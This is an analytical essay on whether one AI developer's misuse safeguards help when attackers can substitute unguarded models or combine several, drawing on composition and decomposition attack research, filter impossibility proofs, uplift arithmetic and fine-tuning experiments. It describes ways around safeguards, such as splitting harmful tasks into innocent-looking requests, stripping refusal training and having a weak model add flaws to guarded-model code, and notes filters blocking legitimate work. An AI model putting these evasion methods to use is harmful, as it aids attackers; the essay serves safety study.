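# Unguarded substitutes and combinations of models: what one AI developer's misuse safeguards can still achieve

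## Two ways around a guarded model

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as running frauds, breaking into computer systems, or preparing an attack with a biological weapon. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, try to prevent misuse with safeguards. A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop misuse of its model, from training the model to decline certain requests to closing the accounts of people who keep making them.

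A company's safeguards cover only its own models. Some other developers offer models with weak safeguards, or models that anyone can download and alter. An attacker can pick whichever model will help, or use several on one job. So it is unclear how much harm a single careful developer prevents by guarding its own model.

### What the safeguards do

A guarded model is one that its developer offers with working safeguards, usually through the developer's own website or programming interface. The model answers requests on computers the developer controls, so the developer can step in at any point between receiving a request and returning the answer.

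Refusal training changes the model itself. In the best-known version, people rate the model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones rated well, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also write attacks against their own model and train it to resist them. But they can only train against failures they have examples of, and according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, attackers consistently find new attacks that work on state-of-the-art models.

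Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what the user sends and what the main model produces. If either looks harmful, the filter blocks the exchange. Such filters are now standard for frontier models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), though they add delay and computing cost. The developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set the filters for Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones would get through. As a result, legitimate users had ordinary work refused.

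In account monitoring, the developer keeps records of users' activity over time, searches them for patterns of misuse and can end service to the people responsible. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that its staff can study jailbreaks and respond to them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A monitoring system that assesses each request together with earlier ones is a stateful defence. It is the only safeguard that might detect a harmful project in which each request looks fine by itself.

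None of these safeguards is reliable alone, so developers stack them and hope that one layer catches what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time on major models released up to mid-2025.

A developer that runs its own model can also switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because officials had learned of a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The company trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and brought the model back on July 1.

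### What an open-weight release removes

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the model on their own or rented machines.

Most of the safeguards depend on the developer standing between the user and the model, which it no longer does once the weights are published. The developer can't monitor requests, because they no longer pass through its computers, and it has no accounts to close. It can ship a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program that the user can leave out. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such add-ons trivial to disable. The developer can't fully withdraw the model either. A hosting site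 can take it down, which deters casual misusers, but copies remain on other people's disks. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, users don't have to install it.

Refusal training does come with the weights, since it is part of them. But a user who holds the weights can train the model further, and the Institute's researchers report that people can remove its safeguards quickly and cheaply. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Of these responses, 57% were full refusals, but the two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

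A safeguard that holds up better is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and later users have less to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found this more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training. However, filtering web-sized datasets is hard, and it protects only models whose developers choose to do it.

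Open-weight models have large benefits. Researchers can study them, and organisations that cannot afford to train a model can adapt one and keep their data in-house. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their wide spread as inevitable and says they are only several months behind frontier models.

An unguarded model is one that will help with harmful requests, either because it never had effective safeguards or because someone removed them. It can be closed or open-weight, since developers of closed models differ greatly in how well they protect them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading closed models. FAR.AI found no general method costing less than about $14,000 for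 Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300, which will not hold up a serious attacker for long.

### Through the safeguard, or around it

An attacker who faces a guarded model has three routes, and a developer can do quite different things about each.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a guarded model do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model. They range in severity from narrow ones, which unlock a single behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. Both kinds defeat the safeguard, and the developer can respond by improving it, as Anthropic did with its new filter.

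Substitution means doing the whole harmful task with an unguarded model. The attacker never uses the careful developer's model, so the developer can't detect the misuse through its filters or account records. Better safeguards on that model don't affect this attacker, though they may lead more people to use unguarded models instead.

Composition means using several models for one task, each for the steps it can do and does not refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) set out the idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observing that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent steps with easy but harmful ones. The attacker splits the task into these steps, which is called decomposition, then uses the guarded frontier model for the difficult ones and a weaker model that does not refuse for the harmful ones.

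A man wants an elaborate birthday cake with a rude message on top, but the best bakery in town doesn't write rude messages. He could tell the baker that the phrase is an old family motto, which would be a jailbreak. He could ask his nephew, who will write anything but can barely bake, to make the whole cake. That is substitution, and the cake will be poor. Or he could combine their work by ordering the cake with a blank top and having his nephew add the message. The bakery would then have done all the difficult work on the rude cake without breaking its rule.

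Jones and colleagues describe this as a kind of game. The attacker has a set of models and wants an output that meets a goal. At each turn, the attacker reviews everything produced so far, chooses a model and a question, and receives an answer. The attacker wins if an answer meets the goal within a fixed number of turns. With only one model, this is ordinary misuse. The advantage comes from having models with different strengths, such as one that is capable and one that is compliant. Someone who could produce the harmful output unaided gains nothing from combining models, so the game matters for attackers who lack the skill, or who want to automate the work and cannot attend to each case.

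The guarded model does not malfunction at any point in this. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned frontier model, one that never produces a malicious output, can enable harm, and that the risk would remain even if jailbreaks became impossible. In their experiments, pairs of models succeeded at harmful tasks far more often than either model alone, which gives the conclusion some support.

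Not everyone classifies these methods the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces as a jailbreak technique, which is reasonable because an attacker can send every piece to the same guarded model in separate conversations, without using a second model. The useful test is whether the guarded model received any request that its developer would have wanted it to refuse. If a harmful step got through in disguise, the safeguard failed and the developer can try to repair it. If the model received only requests of the kind that students and engineers routinely make, there is no faulty refusal to repair. The developer could look for suspicious patterns across many requests, or it could start refusing innocent help, which would also deny that help to everyone who wanted it for innocent reasons.

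### Uplift

How much any of this matters depends on what the attacker could have done anyway. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using a model, compared with the best alternative without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give a version that researchers can measure. For a set T of harmful tasks,

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

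Here r_attack is the share of the tasks an attacker completes with help from a strong guarded model, by any route, and r_weak is the share a weak unguarded model completes when someone simply asks it.

Suppose an attacker would succeed 60% of the time with a frontier model that refused nothing, and 10% of the time with the best unguarded model available. Safeguards that completely block this attacker from using the frontier model lower the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If a new open-weight model then lets the attacker succeed 60% of the time, the safeguards are just as strong as before but no longer lower this attacker's chance of success.

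Combining models can cause the same loss without any new model. If the unguarded model stays at 10%, but the attacker reaches 60% by asking the guarded model only for innocent help and finishing the job elsewhere, then the guarded model has given its full uplift and the safeguards have prevented none of it. So a safeguard's value is the difference between what the attacker could do without it and what the attacker can still do by the best route it leaves open.

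Researchers compute uplift in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of success with AI by the chance without it, which would make the first case above a sixfold uplift. A ratio can look alarming when the starting chance is tiny. The choice of baseline matters more than the formula. Tech Against Terrorism compares a model's answer with what a competent person could gather from public sources, and by that standard around a third of the responses in its pilot gave real assistance. But a model can be much more helpful than a search engine and still add nothing to what another available model would provide. Brown and colleagues use another model as the baseline, which is closer to the attacker's real choice, but this overstates the uplift if the baseline is weaker than the best unguarded model available.

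Brown and colleagues also point out that easy tasks cannot reveal uplift. They found that most existing misuse tests can be solved with a web search or an unguarded open-weight model. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions of one widely used test, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. If a developer's model refuses every question on such a test, the result doesn't show whether the refusals kept anyone from getting the answers.

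This point was central to the Fable 5 affair. Amazon researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had therefore exposed nothing special, and it has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks partly by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the think tank CNAS (2026) described the jailbreak's exact severity as still contested. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it also implies that if weaker models can do the same work without a jailbreak, blocking it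 in Fable 5 protected very little.

Taken further, that reasoning leads to the first of two answers about what one developer's safeguards are for, which is that they serve no purpose. On this view, an attacker whom one company turns away will go to another company or download a model, and will return to the first company only for help that nobody would think of refusing. The subtitle of FAR.AI's leaderboard, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", comes close to this view, though FAR.AI treats it as a reason for a minimum standard that all developers would meet.

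The rival answer is that safeguards still matter, but only at the hard steps, meaning those that neither the attacker nor any available unguarded model can do reliably. If a harmful task contains such a step, the attacker needs the frontier model for it, and a refusal there can stop the whole project even if other models help with everything else. On this view, a developer gains little by refusing what any downloaded model would supply, and should focus its safeguards on the few things that only its own model can do. This works only if harmful tasks contain hard steps and the developer can recognise those steps as harmful, either alone or alongside the user's other requests.

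## Theory: which steps of a task a safeguard can still protect

Both answers depend on how a harmful task divides into steps and on what a developer can learn from one step alone. Most filters judge one exchange at a time. Theorists have shown that no such filter can guarantee safety, however accurate it is. This result doesn't rule out partial protection, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much is possible.

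### Why judging single outputs cannot guarantee safety

The argument comes from *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which treats a filter as a function f. The developer chooses a set P of permissible texts. The filter leaves any text x in P unchanged, so f(x) = x, and replaces any other text with one from P, such as a refusal.

Suppose this filter never makes a mistake. A forbidden text w still consists of simpler pieces, arranged by some structure S:

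$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n\})$$

A user who knows the structure can request each piece in a separate conversation. If every piece belongs to P, the filter correctly passes them all, and the user puts w together outside the developer's system. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because this one made no error. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described much the same loophole in his Laws of Robotics, where several robots together poison a human by each doing something that looks innocent to it.

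The developer could shrink P until no harmful combination remains, but Glukhov and colleagues show that this could mean allowing only a single output. If a filter allows even two different outputs and the model follows instructions well enough, a user can let one output stand for 0 and the other for 1, and recover a forbidden text one bit per conversation. This attack needs rather odd requests, which a filter on inputs might catch. Ordinary pieces are the bigger worry in practice, because the requests for them look as harmless as the answers.

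The same paper has two more impossibility arguments, about a different weakness. One rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. The other is that if the user and the model share a code that the filter doesn't have, any innocent-looking output could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must stop disguised content has to block every output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for inputs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they construct a model for which an attacker can hide harmful requests from any filter that runs much faster than the model.

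In those cases the harmful content passes through the model in a single exchange, and the filter misses it. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't be enough and that judgment must be built into the model. Composition would get past that remedy too, because each request is harmless on its own.

A follow-up by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each output with a measure of what the attacker learns. For a dangerous question with one correct answer, let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in that answer before talking to the model and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

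$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The first factor keeps trivial gains from being counted as serious. Increases from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the increase to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much because it leaves the attacker fairly sure of the answer.

If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus an extra term if the answers reveal more together than they do separately. A developer who wants to cap the total must therefore cap each answer more tightly the more questions an attacker can ask. One way to do this is to withhold answers at random. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks one unit, and the developer will tolerate a tenth of a unit over ten independent answers. Each answer may then leak 0.01 units on average, so the model can respond to only one request in a hundred. Honest users who ask the same sort of question lose 99% of the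 model's value. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method enforcing such a cap makes the model less useful to honest users, though the loss is smaller when what they want to know has little to do with the dangerous question.

### What the argument takes for granted

The user has to know the structure S. A model that can print letters can supply any forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows the order of the letters. Glukhov and colleagues make this point themselves and say that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

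The pieces also have to exist. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, compare two chances. R is the chance that combining k permitted answers from a real model gives a forbidden result. R* is the same chance for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. They prove that

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

where Δ is the amount by which the real model's average prediction error on such questions exceeds the ideal model's. As models improve, Δ shrinks and R has to lie closer to R*. If the training data contain the scattered parts of something dangerous, R* is high, and a better model tends to hand over more of it. If they don't, R* is low and improvement brings no such danger. So the theorem doesn't imply that better models must be riskier.

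It also gives no usable number for a real model. With five answers, the bound is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.4. Because Δ covers a whole answer, an excess error of 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word) would reach that threshold in 400 tokens.

The 2023 argument also assumes that the filter sees each conversation separately, so it doesn't cover stateful defences. In *Position*, the revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reply that a user can spread the pieces over several accounts or several companies' models. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since proved limits on what a monitor can do when it can't link the accounts.

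Most importantly, the argument is about guarantees. A safeguard that stops 95 attackers in 100 doesn't provide a guarantee, and in that respect it is no different from one that stops none. The revised paper concedes that it focuses on the worst case and that evidence that safeguards usually work may be enough for AI safety. Safeguards that usually work are very useful to a developer deciding what to refuse, but an impossibility proof doesn't help estimate how often they work.

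### The case of several models

Jones and colleagues give the game described earlier a formal statement. The attacker has a set of models M. Each model m turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is what the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. Before turn n, the attacker holds a transcript τ, a list of the models, prompts and outputs from all earlier turns. The attacker is a function a that uses M, τ and r to choose the next prompt and the next model:

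$$a(M, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n)$$

The attacker wins by reaching r(oₙ) = 1 within N turns.

The definition doesn't limit what the attacker can put in a prompt. Someone able to write the harmful output could paste it in and ask a model to copy it, so every model that can repeat text would count as misused. One model would do as well as two, for reasons unrelated to either model. We can therefore learn from the game only about attackers who can't do the task alone, either because no human can or because, as in most of Jones and colleagues' experiments, they have to fix one automated strategy in advance. Combining models helps people who know enough to divide the task but not enough to finish it.

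The model leaves out two other things that matter for safeguards. First, each output depends only on the current prompt, so the game doesn't cover stateful defences, such as tracking users over time. Second, the test r applies only to a text, so winning the game is not enough to cause a harm that also requires laboratory work or a victim who believes a lie.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents the smallest case of the danger, in which a forbidden goal requires two capabilities and each of two agents has a different one. Neither agent can reach the goal alone, but the pair can. Spera, who has filed a provisional patent on methods for checking such systems, acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Because the attacker needs both capabilities, withholding either one is enough to block the goal. The impossibility argument applies to an attacker who can get every necessary capability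 somewhere, so a safeguard can still work where one of them has only one source.

### A five-step example

The following example uses invented numbers. A harmful task has five steps, and all of them have to succeed. An unguarded model and a frontier model without safeguards have these chances of completing each step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
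| Unguarded model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | about 2% |
| Frontier model | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | about 50% |

The last column is the product of the other five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains that if a task succeeds only when every subtask does, and the subtasks fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of completing each subtask. This is why the unguarded model almost never finishes the task, even though it is decent at three of the steps.

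Now the developer adds safeguards, and the attacker uses the unguarded model wherever the frontier model refuses. For now, we assume that each refusal holds and that the attacker can't disguise the step. The table also includes a later date, when a new unguarded model has higher chances of success on steps 4 and 5 (0.6 and 0.5).

| Where the frontier model refuses | Attacker's success with the first unguarded model | Attacker's success with the improved one |
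|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 50% |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 36% | 36% |
| Steps 4 and 5 | 2.7% | 27% |
| All five steps | 1.9% | 19% |

The case for a narrow safeguard is strongest with the first unguarded model, because nearly all the protection comes from the two hard steps. Switching to the frontier model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by about 1.4 on the three easy steps combined and by about 19 on the two hard ones. Refusing only step 5 would cut the attacker's chance of completing the task to 7%. Once the developer refuses steps 4 and 5, also refusing the other three prevents less than one more success per hundred attempts and denies help to everyone who wanted it for ordinary reasons.

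With the improved model, a complete block still lowers the attacker's chance from 50% to 19%. That reduction is much smaller than before, though the developer did nothing to cause the change. The case for refusing only the hard steps also gets weaker. Refusing the three easy steps as well used to lower the attacker's chance by less than a percentage point, and now lowers it by more than seven, because the attacker gets through the former bottleneck often enough for small gains on the easy steps to matter. A developer whose lead is shrinking may find that its narrow safeguards fall further short of a complete block than they used to, while a complete block itself also achieves less.

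### When safeguards are moot, and when their job is only narrower

The same calculation works for any number of steps. Let uᵢ be the unguarded model's chance at step i, fᵢ the frontier model's chance, and B the set of steps for which the frontier model's refusal actually holds. If the attacker uses the better available model each time, the chance of success is

$$\prod_{i \in B} u_i \times \prod_{i \notin B} \max(u_i, f_i)$$

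A refusal matters only where fᵢ is well above uᵢ. If the attacker can do a step by hand better than the unguarded model can, the attacker's own chance replaces uᵢ. Safeguards therefore make no difference if unguarded models have caught up on every step, so that no hard step remains, or if the attacker can request every remaining hard step in a harmless form, so that none of them belongs to B. In the example, an attacker with harmless versions of steps 4 and 5 is back at 36% even if the frontier model refuses everything else.

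That second situation can occur. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 91 tasks that meet three conditions: the guarded model refuses the task when asked directly, the attacker's own model can't do it alone, and the attacker's model can split it into requests that a filter judging each one alone should allow. The attacker needs the guarded model for these tasks, but none of the individual requests gives it a reason to refuse.

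*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks that divide into six subtasks on average. Three guard models, shown each subtask without its context, rated about 97% of them benign. The benchmark's designers chose tasks that would divide into harmless-looking pieces, so this figure measures how guard models rate such pieces but doesn't estimate how common such tasks are among those attackers really want to do. Even in this benchmark, if each of six subtasks had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged subtask.

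Safeguards can still do a narrower job only if a task has at least one hard step that the attacker can't disguise, and the refusal at that step withholds what the attacker needs. When Liao and colleagues gave several models innocent-looking pieces of harmful tasks, DeepSeek refused 11% outright, and its answers were comparatively unhelpful once combined. GPT-5.2 gave partial refusals 19% of the time, the highest rate in the test, yet its combined answers were among the more useful ones. This is only suggestive, because the models differed in other ways too, but it fits the arithmetic, which depends on the attacker's chance of success after the refusal.

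Theory can't settle whether real tasks contain such steps. That takes measurements, and human trials.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

The example treats the steps as independent, but multiplication is also exact if each number is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models cyberattacks in roughly this way. The result can be wrong when the steps are measured separately and then multiplied. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), multiplying estimates for the phases of one kind of network attack gives a success rate of 0.084, while evidence on complete attacks by a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives 0.60. The report leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question. One possible reason is that a capable agent that fails at one phase can back up and try another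 way, which a simple product doesn't account for.

Ord first proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, so that doubling its length squares the chance of success. In 2026 he changed his mind after a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind that analysis can't determine which view is right, because a mixture of easy and difficult tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. Zhao then ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps, partly because the prompts were longer. If this carries over to harmful tasks, an attacker who sends short, separate requests may get better work at each step than one who asks for everything at once.

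The dependence that matters for safeguards is between models. The example assumes that the unguarded model's chance at step 4 is 0.3 no matter which model did steps 1 to 3. But good earlier work may make later steps easier, and in one of Jones and colleagues' methods the weak model uses the frontier model's solutions to related harmless problems when it attempts the harmful one. Suppose such help raises the unguarded model's chances on the two hard steps to 0.5 and 0.3. If the frontier model refuses those steps, the attacker still has a 13% chance of success, five times the figure in the table.

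The assumption of a single attempt favours the defender even more. If the attacker gets ten tries at each step and can clearly tell when one has worked, the unguarded model alone completes the task 63% of the time. If the attacker learns only at the end whether the task succeeded, the chance that at least one of ten complete attempts works is 18%. So a hard step is a much better barrier when failure is slow to show, expensive or likely to alert someone.

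These figures assume that each try is independent, which overstates how much retrying helps the attacker. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which repeated runs of a model on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge will probably still lack it on the tenth try. At the extreme, a 0.1 chance of success means that the model can do one such task in ten and will never do the other nine, so retrying gains nothing.

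The developer in the example also knows which steps are hard, whereas a real developer has to estimate this. If it mistakenly refuses steps 3 and 4 and leaves step 5 open, the attacker succeeds 16% of the time instead of 2.7%. Which steps it should refuse can also change whenever somebody else releases a model, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing a model for as long as they offer it.

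Finally, the attacker in the example always divides the task correctly. If a beginner finds a workable plan only half the time, every figure that depends on combining models falls by half. The difficulty of planning protects against beginners more than experts, and perhaps not for long, since Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user may be able to get the plan from the model itself. Planning is then one more step, and a developer has to ask, as with any other step, whether an unguarded model can do it and whether the request looks harmful.

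## Experiments that pair a guarded model with an unguarded one

Researchers have tested composition in two forms. In the simpler one, the attacker uses both models on the same job. In the other, the attacker trains the unguarded model on harmless answers from the guarded model, then does the harmful job with the unguarded model alone. The second form should worry the guarded model's developer more, because the trained model becomes a substitute for the guarded one and the developer can't take the answers back.

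### Two models on one job

In April and May 2024, Jones and colleagues ran experiments with models that are now outdated. The guarded models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (from most to least capable) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. They paired these with weaker open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 2 family, two models from the French company Mistral, and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

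A person can easily see how to divide some tasks. One task was to write a working program with a hidden security flaw, which an attacker might try to slip into a shared software project. Most of the difficulty lies in writing the program, and nobody would refuse to help with that, so the guarded model wrote a sound program and the weaker model added the flaw. The researchers tried this on 300 combinations of program and flaw. They made explicit images in much the same way. The guarded model produced an ordinary picture, and the weaker model altered it.

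Other tasks have no obvious harmless part, so Jones and colleagues had the weaker model propose three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The guarded model solved those, and the weaker model then attempted the harmful task using the three solutions as examples. The researchers used this method for 130 hacking scripts and for social media posts meant to turn particular people against a politician.

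A pair might do better than one model because of the partner's skill, or because working in stages helps any model. Jones and colleagues ran two controls to distinguish these explanations. In one, each model attempted the whole task at once. In the other, a single model carried out every stage of the divided task. The table shows some of the results, with Claude 3 Opus as the guarded partner on the text tasks and DALL-E 3 on the image tasks.

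| Task | Weaker model | Weaker model, one request | Weaker model, every stage | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 8% | 22% |
| Explicit images, imaginary settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Persuading one simulated person | Mistral 7B | 47% | 68% | 72% |
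| Persuading two at once | Mistral 7B | 18% | 25% | 34% |

The guarded models alone succeeded 2% of the time or less on all of these, mostly because they refused.

The paper's main result is the 43% in the top row, which came from combining two models that each succeeded about 3% of the time or less alone. Llama 2 70B did badly by itself mostly because it couldn't write the programs, not because it refused. When it carried out both stages, it refused only 3% of the time and still succeeded only 3% of the time.

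But an attacker in 2024 could have chosen a better open-weight model than Llama 2 70B. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, had a success rate of 24% alone, and Mixtral had 25%. The fair baseline for uplift is therefore 25%. The best pair reached 50%, so innocent programming help from Opus doubled the attacker's success rate. This is a large effect, though much smaller than the thirteenfold rise for Llama 2 70B. The benefit also varied with the pairing, and Mixtral gained only six percentage points from Opus and nothing from Haiku.

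The guarded model didn't need to be the best available either. Llama 2 70B reached 39% with Haiku and 43% with Opus, each with a margin of error of about three points. The attacker lacked ordinary programming skill, and even the smallest Claude had enough of it. Open-weight models have since acquired it too. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivals Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. The programs in the 2024 experiment were at the level of an advanced programming class, so an attacker with GLM-5.2 has little reason to involve a guarded model. For these tasks, using an unguarded model alone has probably replaced combining it with a guarded one.

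On the hacking scripts, the best pair solved 28 of the 130 tasks and the best single model solved 14. The difference is real, but its size is uncertain. In one control, Claude 3 Haiku, a guarded model, unexpectedly solved 14 tasks when it carried out every stage itself, compared with 5 when asked directly. Its refusals fell from 85% to 55% once it had the harmless solutions to work from. Dividing the task therefore weakened a guarded model's refusals even without a second model.

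The persuasion results show why the controls matter. With one target, the pair raised success from 47% to 72%, but Mistral 7B reached 68% by going through the stages alone. Claude's help added four percentage points, which could be chance. When the posts had to work on two people at once, going through the stages added about eight points and Claude's help added about eight more. Jones and colleagues suggest that a capable partner matters more on harder tasks. That would fit the idea that attackers need a frontier model mainly for hard steps, but two difficulty levels are weak evidence for it.

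In some pairs, the weaker model's refusals limited success. Llama 2 13B declined over 80% of the requests to add a flaw, and none of its pairs succeeded more than 4% of the time. The smaller Llama 2 7B refused less often and reached a success rate of 11%. Attackers can now avoid this problem easily because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

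### Generated tasks and a model as judge

Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the answers by reading them. Jones and colleagues explain that paying experts to check 12,000 programs would have cost too much, and they admit that some of their own team struggled to judge the code without an AI model's help. A lenient judge would have raised the scores of single models and pairs alike, so it would bias the comparison only if it favored polished-looking code, which pairs that included Claude were more likely to produce.

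The image experiment is a useful check because the researchers judged the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each had been made. The pair still did much better in all three sets of 100 pictures, succeeding 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best single-model results.

The persuasion experiment is the least convincing of the four. GPT-4 simulated the targets, based on old posts from accounts that belonged to a Russian disinformation operation. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-4 predicted that fictitious people would change their minds.

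Jones and colleagues also tried only weak jailbreaks, and they suspect that a good one would have outperformed their pairs of models on some tasks. An attacker with a good jailbreak in 2024 wouldn't have needed a second model, though attackers who couldn't find one could still have combined models.

The experiments never measured what the guarded models could have done without refusals, which is their biggest omission for judging what safeguards are worth. If an unrestricted Claude 3 Opus would have written working flawed code 55% of the time, its safeguards prevented almost nothing, because the best pair reached 50%. If it would have done so 95% of the time, the safeguards prevented nearly half of the possible successes, even though the attacker had found a way around them.

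### Training on harmless answers

A newer experiment, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison. It covers eight tasks related to chemical weapons, from safety precautions to production. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models supplied most of the answers.

The researchers started with ordinary chemistry questions and removed any about chemicals with an obvious use in weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the remaining questions. They then took a version of an open-weight model whose refusals someone else had already removed, and trained it on the questions and answers. The trained model attempted the eight harmful tasks alone.

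To describe the result, they compared the scores m of three models. W is the open-weight model before training, F is the same model after training, and S is the frontier model with its refusals bypassed by a jailbreak. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

A value of 0 means that the training achieved nothing, and a value of 1 means that the open-weight model caught up with the unrestricted frontier model. The researchers also tested the models on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, and those scores make a convenient example. On a scale from 0 to 8, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 before training and 1.41 after, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 2.6. This gives

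$$\frac{1.41 - 0.81}{2.6 - 0.81} = \frac{0.60}{1.79} \approx 0.34$$

so training closed about a third of the gap on those tasks.

On the harmful tasks, the same model recovered 38.8% of the gap on average. Three other open-weight models also improved, and the smallest recovered 24.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues rightly present this as a weakness of safeguards. But a frontier model that refused nothing would by definition give an attacker the whole gap, so the safeguards still withheld about 60% of the gain.

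The meaning of these percentages depends on how answers are scored. Earlier tests counted how many expected technical keywords an answer contained. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in good answers and found that this method detected only about a tenth of them. In their own method, another AI model compares each part of an answer with the same part of several reference answers, and a score of 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

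To check the method, the researchers had experts compare 120 pairs of answers. The AI grader's choice matched the experts' 88% of the time, and the keyword count's matched 75% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 72% of the time, so the grader's 88% is clearly better but less impressive than it first sounds. Because longer answers tend to score higher, the researchers kept answers to about the same length in all but one of their experiments.

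The grader still missed about half of the planted mistakes. In this field one mistake can ruin the whole procedure, so a plan's average quality can improve a lot while its chance of working stays near zero. Recovering 39% of the gap in quality therefore doesn't mean recovering 39% of the gap in an attacker's chance of success.

The frontier model was not a very high standard either. On the harmless tasks, procedures from a chemistry journal scored 4.6, far above Claude's 2.6. Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that models probably do worse on these research-level problems than on the harmful tasks.

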